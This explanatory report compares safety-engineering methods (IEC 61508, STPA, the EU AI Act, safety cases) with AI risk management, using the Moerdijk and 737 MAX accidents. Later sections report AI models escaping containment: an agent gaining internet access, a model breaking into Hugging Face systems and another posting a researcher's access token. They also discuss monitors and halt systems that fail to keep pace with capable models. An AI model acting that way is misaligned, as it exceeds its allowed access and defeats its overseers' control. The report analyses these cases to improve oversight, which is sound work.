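Article 9 ranks risk-reduction measures in much the same order as IEC 61508. It requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. The data collected under Article 72 feed back into the risk analysis.

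Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers a wider range of risks than IEC 61508, since it includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It applies to a recruitment system that unfairly rejects applicants, although no engineer could specify a condition for automatically shutting the system down when this happens. Article 15 is less strict than aviation rules about learning in service. It allows systems to keep learning after release if their developers control the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later training.

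None of the four articles contains a number comparable to a safety integrity level. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, to supply the method. The May 2026 draft follows the structure of product-safety risk management, using the same loop from hazards to post-release monitoring that ISO 14971 uses for medical devices. It lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow the standard equally well and release similar systems with very different failure rates. An auditor could ask each company to justify its threshold, but would have no common limit to check it against.

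The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift. An amendment of July 2026 set both dates, postponing the original ones.

Manufacturers had complained that the Act duplicates their existing duties. The maker of an AI-based medical device, for example, must already manage risks and collect data after release under the device rules. The original Act lets such companies combine the two sets of procedures and documents. The amendment gives them more time, but the extra time does not remove the overlap.

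Aviation avoids most of the problem because the Act's duties do not apply to aircraft directly. Under Article 108, they apply through aviation's own safety rules, which is why EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would create a similar arrangement for medical devices. Companies would then deal with one set of rules, though the protection would depend on how faithfully each sector's regulator carried over the Act's requirements.

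### Process evidence and failure rates

Critics argue that this approach shows how a company built a component but not how often the component fails. A team can meet every data requirement, keep its test set untouched and file complete records, and still release a runway detector that is wrong too often.

Supporters answer that regulators already accept conventional software without a proven failure rate. Under IEC 61508, developers can rely on the required methods instead of measuring a failure rate, and aviation engineers assign software a development assurance level but no failure rate. Supporters argue that demanding a proven rate from a neural network would hold it to a standard that ordinary flight control software does not meet.

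The reply is fair but incomplete, because the conventional argument has support that learning assurance lacks. Software developed with the older methods has seldom failed dangerously over decades of service, while learned components are only starting to build a service record. Reviewers also cannot read a large network the way they read code.

Engineers can measure the error rates of learned components directly. Combined with a well-defined operational design domain and a sound process, these measurements can make a reasonable case for using the components in functions whose failure a crew can handle. For the most critical functions, the tolerable error rates are so low that the evidence would have to come mainly from the process, where there is the least track record.

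EASA plans to revisit its limits once it has more experience, which will come from the less critical functions it now permits. A component could perform well in those functions for years and still fail far too often for level A, since a failure rate of one in a million flight hours would hardly show up in the records of a small fleet.

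## The view that safety must be assessed for the whole system

Those who would keep AI outside the safety function rely on a trustworthy backup, while those who would extend the lifecycle rely on a well-tested learned component. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that reliable parts of either kind do not guarantee a safe system. According to Leveson, accidents often happen while every part works as specified, because the people, software and organisations in charge did not control the system adequately.

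### The Moerdijk explosion

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands as one example. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and the gas they produced raised the pressure.

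Liquid then rose too high in a separation vessel. To keep it out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, an automatic device closed the line to the flare. This also trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the warm-up was too slow, and added heat. Soon the pressure was rising faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

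The automatic device and the relief valves all worked as designed, so a proof test would have found no fault in them. But the device protected the flare by closing the path that would have brought the reactor out of danger.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a model of the process's current state, such as an operator's mental picture or a set of variables in a program. An accident happens when the system breaks a safety constraint, such as a pressure limit, often because the controller's model no longer matches reality. The same scheme applies to managers controlling engineers and regulators controlling companies. At Moerdijk, government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had documented the right procedures, and made only a few spot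 checks on whether staff used them.

This accident model is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It still covers broken parts, but as one cause among several.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. This made the aircraft handle enough like earlier 737s that pilots of those aircraft would need no simulator training. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

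On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash and concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The crash is therefore not a pure example of an accident in which every part worked. But MCAS followed its specification, and the faulty sensor does not explain why one wrong reading could bring down an airliner.

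Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which allowed a failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for "hazardous", the next grade up, was once in 10 million. From a single failure, KNKT estimated a rate of roughly one sensor failure per million hours, so a single sensor easily met the limit for "major" but missed the limit for "hazardous" by a factor of ten. The wider 737 fleet had 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by these sensors, in over 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million, which also met the limit for "major". The design passed because the rating was wrong, without any error in the failure rate, and the rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react.

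### The steps of STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems before an accident. Analysts can begin while the design is still a rough concept. The 737 MAX illustrates the method's four steps.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than IEC does, to mean a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, one hazard is an aircraft so far out of balance that its pilots cannot hold it level. The corresponding safety constraint is that automatic trim must never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract.

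They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback each controller receives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design on the basis of Boeing's documents. Boeing guides the pilots through manuals and training. The pilots and MCAS both move the stabiliser, so two controllers can work against each other.

In the third step, the analysts go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this.

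| How a command can be unsafe | MCAS | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | Does not lower the nose near a stall | Do not switch off the electric trim |
| Given when it is dangerous | Lowers the nose in a normal climb | Switch the electric trim back on while the sensor is still wrong |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Lowers the nose again 5 seconds after the pilots correct it | Switch off the electric trim only when the aircraft is badly out of balance |
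| Lasts too long or stops too soon | Keeps lowering the nose while the captain pulls back | Stop correcting before the aircraft is back in balance |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe command. MCAS could lower the nose in a normal climb because the one sensor it uses reads too high. Pilots could leave the electric trim on because their manual does not mention MCAS. Each scenario leads to a requirement. For example, MCAS must compare the aircraft's two sensors and stay off if they disagree, as it does in Boeing's redesigned software.

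The table is easy to fill in after the accidents. It shows that STPA can classify each of these errors, but not that a team using it in 2012 would have found them.

### Why the existing protections failed

Boeing formally applied lifecycle risk management to the 737 MAX. In 2012 it assessed the hazards of MCAS, which could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016 Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees nose-down in total, so it would now reach the stop after two uncorrected activations instead of seven. Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept the "major" rating. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether pilots ever tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. Boeing did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

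In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same reading would set off. Boeing discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

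Leveson would also look for the causes of these decisions in the company's management. Boeing decided to expand MCAS in March 2016. That month, it also began proposing to leave the function out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The trade outlet AirInsight quotes a congressional finding that Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

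Monitoring also failed. The cockpit was supposed to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Business Jet Traveler, citing the same congressional investigation, reported that the alert did not work on about 80% of the 737 MAX fleet. Without it, pilots and mechanics had more trouble finding the fault. Other warnings worked, but they came all at once and pointed to several different problems.

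The fallback was a pair of switches that cut power to the electric trim. Pilots could then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted movement within 3 seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to one in a company simulator. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew used the switches and landed safely, but it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out what to do. Their report mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, and the next crew never used the switches.

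Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to cut power to the trim with the switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did cut the power, but the aircraft was already far out of balance and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then lowered the nose once more. The switches worked, but by themselves they could only stop the trim from moving further, not bring the aircraft back into balance.

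### The critique of AI assurance

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that much of AI safety repeats the mistake of confusing reliable parts with safe systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Dobbe argues that a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts for aviation, for example, are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe's example of a reliable model that is unsafe is accurate facial recognition in the hands of people who want to persecute a group. This example involves deliberate misuse, which goes well beyond what most engineers mean by "safety".

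A healthcare model is a better example of an AI accident without a malfunction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers used the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were concerned about bias. More accurate cost predictions would not have removed this bias, because the error was in choosing to predict cost.

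Kroll and colleagues treat benchmark scores, robustness and alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as properties of a component. They consider these necessary but not enough to establish safety. Boeing relied on similar evidence when it told regulators about the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, where the subsystem worked differently.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe match each of three problems from a well-known 2016 list to a real case. The list sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong, and they look for causes that such a list leaves out.

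The critique applies most strongly to developers who present test scores as proof of safety. It applies less to EASA's learning assurance, which is tied to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Keeping AI outside the safety function does not answer the critique, because a company can verify a backup perfectly and still give the operator no way to tell that the backup has taken over.

### STPA applied to AI

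Several recent studies apply STPA to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) concludes that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard if the surrounding controls are inadequate.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns this into more specific requirements. The safeguards around a deployed model must always match or exceed its actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. For example, a company might test a monitor on one model and then replace that model with a more capable one. The monitor and the new model may both work as intended, so testing them separately could miss the mismatch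 between them.

A reactor engineer would recognise this as a modification that needs an impact analysis. For AI, the harder part is finding out what the new model can do. Both studies are analyses on paper, and neither shows that following the resulting requirements has reduced a developer's incidents.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an untrusted AI agent. It finds that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends that developers begin with a pilot study by one or two people after a few weeks' training.

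Researchers who share these methods disagree about where to use them. Kroll and colleagues reject the study of hypothetical future AI disasters because it draws attention away from systems already in use, while the loss-of-control studies apply the methods to those disasters.

### Failure rates, analysts and existing rules

STPA gives no failure rates. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, without using the probability of failure. The owner of the reactor could not have used STPA to work out how often to test the pressure trip. A list of several hundred scenarios also gives little guidance on which to fix first or when to stop. Supporters can point to MCAS, where the failure rate met its target and the aircraft crashed anyway. That case supports looking for missing scenarios first and still calculating failure rates afterward.

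The results also depend on the analysts. Leveson writes that the STPA teams in published comparisons with older methods have often been inexperienced and have done the analysis badly. If so, a pilot study by one or two newly trained people may be weak evidence of what the method can do for AI.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that analysts can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer auditing the analysis can check why the requirement is there. The reviewer has no comparable way to find a scenario that the team never thought of. Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, have the same weakness.

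Defenders of the existing standards reply that the standards already require analysis of the whole system. The US version of rule 25.1309 required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action it would have to take. KNKT adds that a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a conventional method that works through the effects of each possible failure, could have identified the dependence on one sensor. Boeing did not have to do one because it had rated the hazard as only "major".

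This reply is strong on the sensor, where an ordinary method would have been enough, but weaker on the pilots. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect their response. The rules covered pilot response but allowed an assumption that nobody had tested under realistic conditions, and that assumption then exempted MCAS from the more rigorous analysis.

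Few studies compare the methods directly. Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the best of them. Before the plant opened, an expert team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers ask what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions departed from the design. The team listed 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve function that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire identified its causes with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

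The result is impressive, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so on that incident STPA could only do as well or better. A fairer test would also include accidents that STPA had missed, or compare both methods on plants chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's forward-collision-avoidance system and found that the methods gave broadly similar results. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they cover different methods and systems. Together they give developers a reason to add STPA where software and operators share control, but little reason to drop the older methods.

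## The dispute over general-purpose AI

An STPA team starts from the losses it wants to prevent and a HAZOP team starts from the plant's drawings, but both know what the system is for. Developers release large language models without one fixed use. The same model may draft a tenancy letter for one customer, write control software for another and answer a third's question about chest pain. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can certify such a model, however much evidence its developer collects. Others think much of established risk management still works, and some developers and the European Union are already acting on that view.

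### What the standards assume

IEC 61508 and related standards assume that a system has a stated use, a bounded domain, hazards that people can list and a known safe state. The reactor's pressure trip has all four, but a general-purpose model lacks them to varying degrees.

The stated use determines what counts as a failure. Suppose someone asks a model for a day of plausible pressure readings, and it invents them. The output is correct if an instructor wants it for a training exercise, but it is a dangerous failure if a technician pastes it into a shift report. The developer cannot count failures without knowing who is asking.

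Even where everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, the model has no single failure rate. The rate depends on the inputs, as it did with the runway detector in low sun, and the developer does not know what mix of questions customers will send. Operators who consult a model mainly in emergencies may get wrong answers far more often than office staff who ask it routine questions.

The domain has no obvious boundary either. Engineers could describe a runway detector's operating conditions by brightness, distance and weather, but a language model accepts any text, and customers keep extending what it can affect. A company that connects the model to its email or maintenance database gives it new ways to cause harm without changing the model.

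The list of hazards is a less clear-cut case. Reactor engineers can work out most hazards from what is in the vessel and what the equipment can do, whereas a complete list for a general-purpose model would have to cover everything people use it for. But a developer can, without listing every use, start from a few very severe outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and work backwards to what the model would have to do, as in a fault tree.

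A developer can usually stop a model, but whether stopping is safe depends on how the model is being used. A chatbot that stops in the middle of a sentence harms almost nobody. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, could stop halfway through changing a plant's valve settings and leave the plant in a condition nobody planned for.

### The case that the methods do not carry over

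Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, considers the lack of a defined use decisive. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that engineers have to derive safety requirements from the harm a system could do in operation, including when it does exactly what its owner wants. For example, an automated car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do so and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

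Khlaaf thinks many AI developers have missed this distinction. They treat a model as safe when it is aligned, or behaves as people intend. Khlaaf regards alignment as a requirement on what the system should do, like reaching the correct lane, and a well-meant requirement can still lead to harm. The developer therefore needs a separate risk assessment, which the number of possible applications makes "intractable" unless the operating domain is defined. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every kind of transport.

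The objection also applies to both routes to a reliability claim in IEC 61508. Khlaaf argues that hardware methods are unsuitable because a model's failures are systematic, and that many software methods, such as formal verification, do not transfer to trained models. The design of a learning system also determines how it learns but not what it learns, so developers could follow every recommended method and still not know how the model will behave.

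The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that best practice from safety engineering is difficult to translate to general-purpose AI. It describes quantitative risk assessment for these systems as "very nascent" and says it is unclear how developers could obtain quantitative safety guarantees.

Khlaaf's argument is convincing against a certificate that declares a model safe for every use, but it does not show that a developer can do nothing useful before anyone has chosen a use. Some harm occurs at that stage. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had built an application with it, so a rule covering only applications would not have applied.

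### The case for adapting risk management

People who want to adapt the existing methods start with risks like this one. They accept that nobody can analyse every use, but think developers can still identify the most serious dangers, decide how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards and make named people responsible.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including STPA. They concluded that these techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that using them is a straightforward step companies should not skip.

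*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, combines such practices into a full process for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The process covers a model's life cycle and consists of risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A developer first sets a tolerable level of risk. Since nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe, the developer then translates that level into testable thresholds for how capable a model may become and how strong the safeguards must be once it is that capable.

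This resembles the allocation of a safety integrity level, but the numbers behind it are much less reliable. For the reactor, the burst rate was the demand rate multiplied by the trip's probability of failure. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests a year for help with serious cyberattacks, and that its safeguards block 99% of them, so 100 get through. If one in 1,000 of those leads to a serious attack, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. If one in ten does, it is 10 a year. The developer can test how many requests the safeguards block, but may have little idea whether one in 1,000 or one in ten is closer to the truth.

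The 99% figure is also less stable than a valve's failure rate because it depends on how people try to get around the refusals. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. A developer of a general-purpose model therefore has to do two jobs that Khlaaf separates: safety engineering, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security engineering, which protects the system from hostile people.

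*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes, for each step of the risk management process, current practice, the difficulties that frontier AI adds and the problems that remain open. It counts a measure as mitigation only if the measure makes harm less likely or less severe. A developer who buys insurance has therefore not mitigated the risk, because insurance moves the cost to someone else and leaves the harm unchanged.

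### Safety cases for models

A developer can offer a safety case instead of a single failure rate. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments such a case could contain. The developer may argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could.

The argument from incapability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable. The interim international report likewise notes that safety cases would be easier to make for systems with limited capabilities. For a highly capable model, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's own behaviour, which are harder to verify.

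OpenAI has adopted the idea as a goal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

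Requiring these safety cases before a training run continues is an advance on certification before sale, because a run can do damage before there is a product. But a reviewer needs a standard to judge the safety case against. A nuclear operator argues that a known plant meets a stated limit, whereas an AI model becomes more capable during training, while its safety case is in force, so the developer also has to say how large a change would invalidate the case.

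### The European code of practice

The European Union has turned part of this approach into a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter commit to identifying and analysing those risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, reducing them and reporting serious incidents.

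The code deals with the lack of a specified use by concentrating on a few kinds of severe harm. OpenAI (2026), which announces a framework for complying with the code and Californian law, lists the corresponding risk areas: offensive cyber operations; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The list does not include ordinary mistakes, such as wrong advice to a patient or a plant operator.

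Commitment 8 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for managing risk within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Providers also have to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026 DG CNECT, the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, published a legal analysis of the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It relates these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

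This part of safety engineering transfers easily, because a company can decide who may stop a model's release without knowing every use of the model. But it does not replace a risk assessment, since a company with an excellent reporting structure could still overlook the most important hazard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Khlaaf had warned in 2023 that people often confuse such management frameworks with the systematic assessment of a particular system's risks.

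A separate dispute concerns who decides how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and allied organisations have taken over a decision that should be made through democratic deliberation, and have weakened the thresholds in the process. The code lets companies propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas aircraft manufacturers cannot choose their own figure in place of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

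### OpenAI's staged controls

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the three stages in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
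| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. Before release, they look again at the alerts it caused during internal use, and outside organisations test the most capable models. An internal safety group can examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

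The stages resemble the phases of a safety lifecycle, and the internal stage gives OpenAI some operating experience before the public is exposed. Awkwardly, though, the company relies more on learned safeguards as the number of people exposed grows. In research, it considers alignment alone too unreliable and relies heavily on network barriers, which engineers can inspect without understanding the model. After release, when far more people could come to harm, it relies more on alignment and on classifiers, which are themselves learned components. The company has a practical reason for this, since customers could not use a completely isolated model.

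OpenAI has also had to use its emergency procedures. On 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run gained limited internet access. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside service, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

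OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and strengthened the barriers. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the pause also covered running those models with tools. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central halt system that tracks research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, explains the delay. Whenever a job requests more output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The software stores recent permissions for a short time, so a job can continue briefly after someone cancels it. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The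 system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while its public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

This design is fail-safe in the strict sense because the software rejects every request that depends on Control Room if Control Room breaks down, much as the reactor's feed valve closes when it loses air. Researchers also do not have to build a stop function into each program, so one researcher's omission cannot disable the halt.

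According to the September figures, the agent remained active for about 162 minutes after its first outside contact. If the employee who acknowledged the alert had immediately halted the run through Control Room, the total would have been under 16 minutes. The halt itself would have taken only 35 seconds of that, so the company would gain little by making it faster. Nearly all the remaining time was spent noticing the problem, which may become harder. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how well current oversight would hold up as models become more capable, and how it could degrade.

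A safety engineer would also want to know how likely the halt is to work when someone needs it. A specified response time is of little use without a low probability of failure on demand, as the stop that failed in September illustrates. OpenAI could estimate that probability with regular proof tests, as technicians do with the pressure trip.

### A halted run as a safe state

A halted training run is a safe state in a limited sense. The model's parameters, or *weights*, are numbers in a file that do nothing unless a computer runs them. The company can store them indefinitely, whereas reagent in a closed vessel can heat up and an aircraft in flight cannot stop where it is. A halt mainly causes delay and leaves equipment idle, which gives managers a reason to restart early.

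Halting the job prevents only its later actions. TechSpot describes an internal OpenAI model that publicly posted a researcher's access token, which works like a password. Stopping the model does not make the token secret again, so someone has to cancel it and check whether anyone used it in the meantime. Other agents reposted public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere, where copies could remain after the agents had stopped. The reactor's safe state required cooling as well as a closed feed valve, because there was already reagent inside. For an agent with outside access, the safe state likewise has to include cancelling its credentials, finding what it changed and warning the people affected.

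Released weights are harder still to deal with. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse further requests, but once others have downloaded the weights, its halt system cannot reach the copies on their equipment. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of a type because each one is registered to a known operator. No equivalent register lists the copies of a downloaded model, and an owner who receives a recall notice can keep the file. The developer therefore has to find a dangerous capability before it releases the weights.

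### Certifying the application

Khlaaf proposes a middle position: leave the general-purpose model uncertified and certify each application that contains it. The application's developer writes an operational design domain that covers the system's purpose, its users, the parts that could lead to harm, the groups that could suffer disproportionately and the assets at stake. A separate risk assessment follows for each intended use.

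Suppose the reactor's owner wants a model to turn handwritten shift notes into maintenance orders. The main hazard is an order that names the wrong valve. A conventional program rejects any valve number that is not on the plant's list, and a technician compares each order with the label on the equipment. Engineers test the system on 2,000 old notes whose correct orders they know. The model names the wrong valve six times, and the program catches four of these errors because the valve numbers are not on the list.

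The other two errors give a rate of 0.1%. If the plant issues 5,000 orders a year, about five wrong ones will reach technicians. If technicians miss one error in ten, they will work on the wrong valve about once every two years. With only two errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be three times as high. The owner might accept that rate for routine lubrication but not for valves that isolate the reactor, and could exclude orders for those valves from the permitted use. None of these steps would have been possible in an assessment of the model alone, without a valve list, technicians or an annual number of orders.

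The owner still depends on the model's developer. If the developer replaces the model behind the same online service, the test results may no longer apply. Under the rules for modifications in IEC 61508, the owner would need an impact analysis before the change, so the contract has to guarantee a fixed version or advance notice of changes. Aviation divides the work similarly, with regulators certifying engines separately and then the complete aircraft. But an engine maker can state thrust and temperature limits that hold in any suitable airframe, while a model developer can offer far fewer such guarantees.

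Certifying applications also takes more work than certifying one model, because each use needs its own analysis. It does not fully solve the problem of probabilities either. Khlaaf leaves how to determine the likelihood of each hazard to future work, and the valve example was easy because there were old notes with known answers, which an application for rare emergencies would not have.

It also would not cover a research model inside a laboratory, where the developer has to rely on its own risk management. A chatbot for the general public is also hard to cover, because its users decide what to use it for after its release. To certify one, a company would have to restrict it to a few defined tasks, which would remove much of what customers pay for.

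## Can rare failures be ruled out before deployment?

A model named the wrong valve several times in 2,000 old notes, so the plant's owner could measure how often that error happens. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must be so rare that a test of ordinary length would contain none. Some people would certify learned components for critical functions, while others would keep AI out of those functions. They disagree largely about what engineers may conclude from a test with no failures.

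### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn), which is about 0.05 when λn is 3. A system with a failure rate above 3 ÷ n would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. After n failure-free hours, engineers can say with 95% confidence that:

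λ ≤ 3 ÷ n

| Highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 10,000 units running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 34 years |

The last row is the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The formula also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match those in service. Strictly, then, engineers who retrain a network have to restart the test from zero. Running 10,000 units at once could produce 300,000 hours of testing in a little over a day, but would cover only one day's weather.

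Two papers made this argument about conventional software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that software has a failure rate, although it does not wear out, because a faulty program fails whenever a certain input arrives, and inputs arrive unpredictably. They calculate that if a program just met a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 114 years to produce one failure.

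Fixing faults as they appear lowers the failure rate too slowly. Butler and Finelli studied six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the required rate. They estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes achieving a reliability target from demonstrating that it has been achieved. A program may well be reliable enough for an airliner even if no one can prove it by testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

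Testing can support less demanding reliability targets. The reactor trip needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, and 1,500 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure for its software. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who can measure software reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

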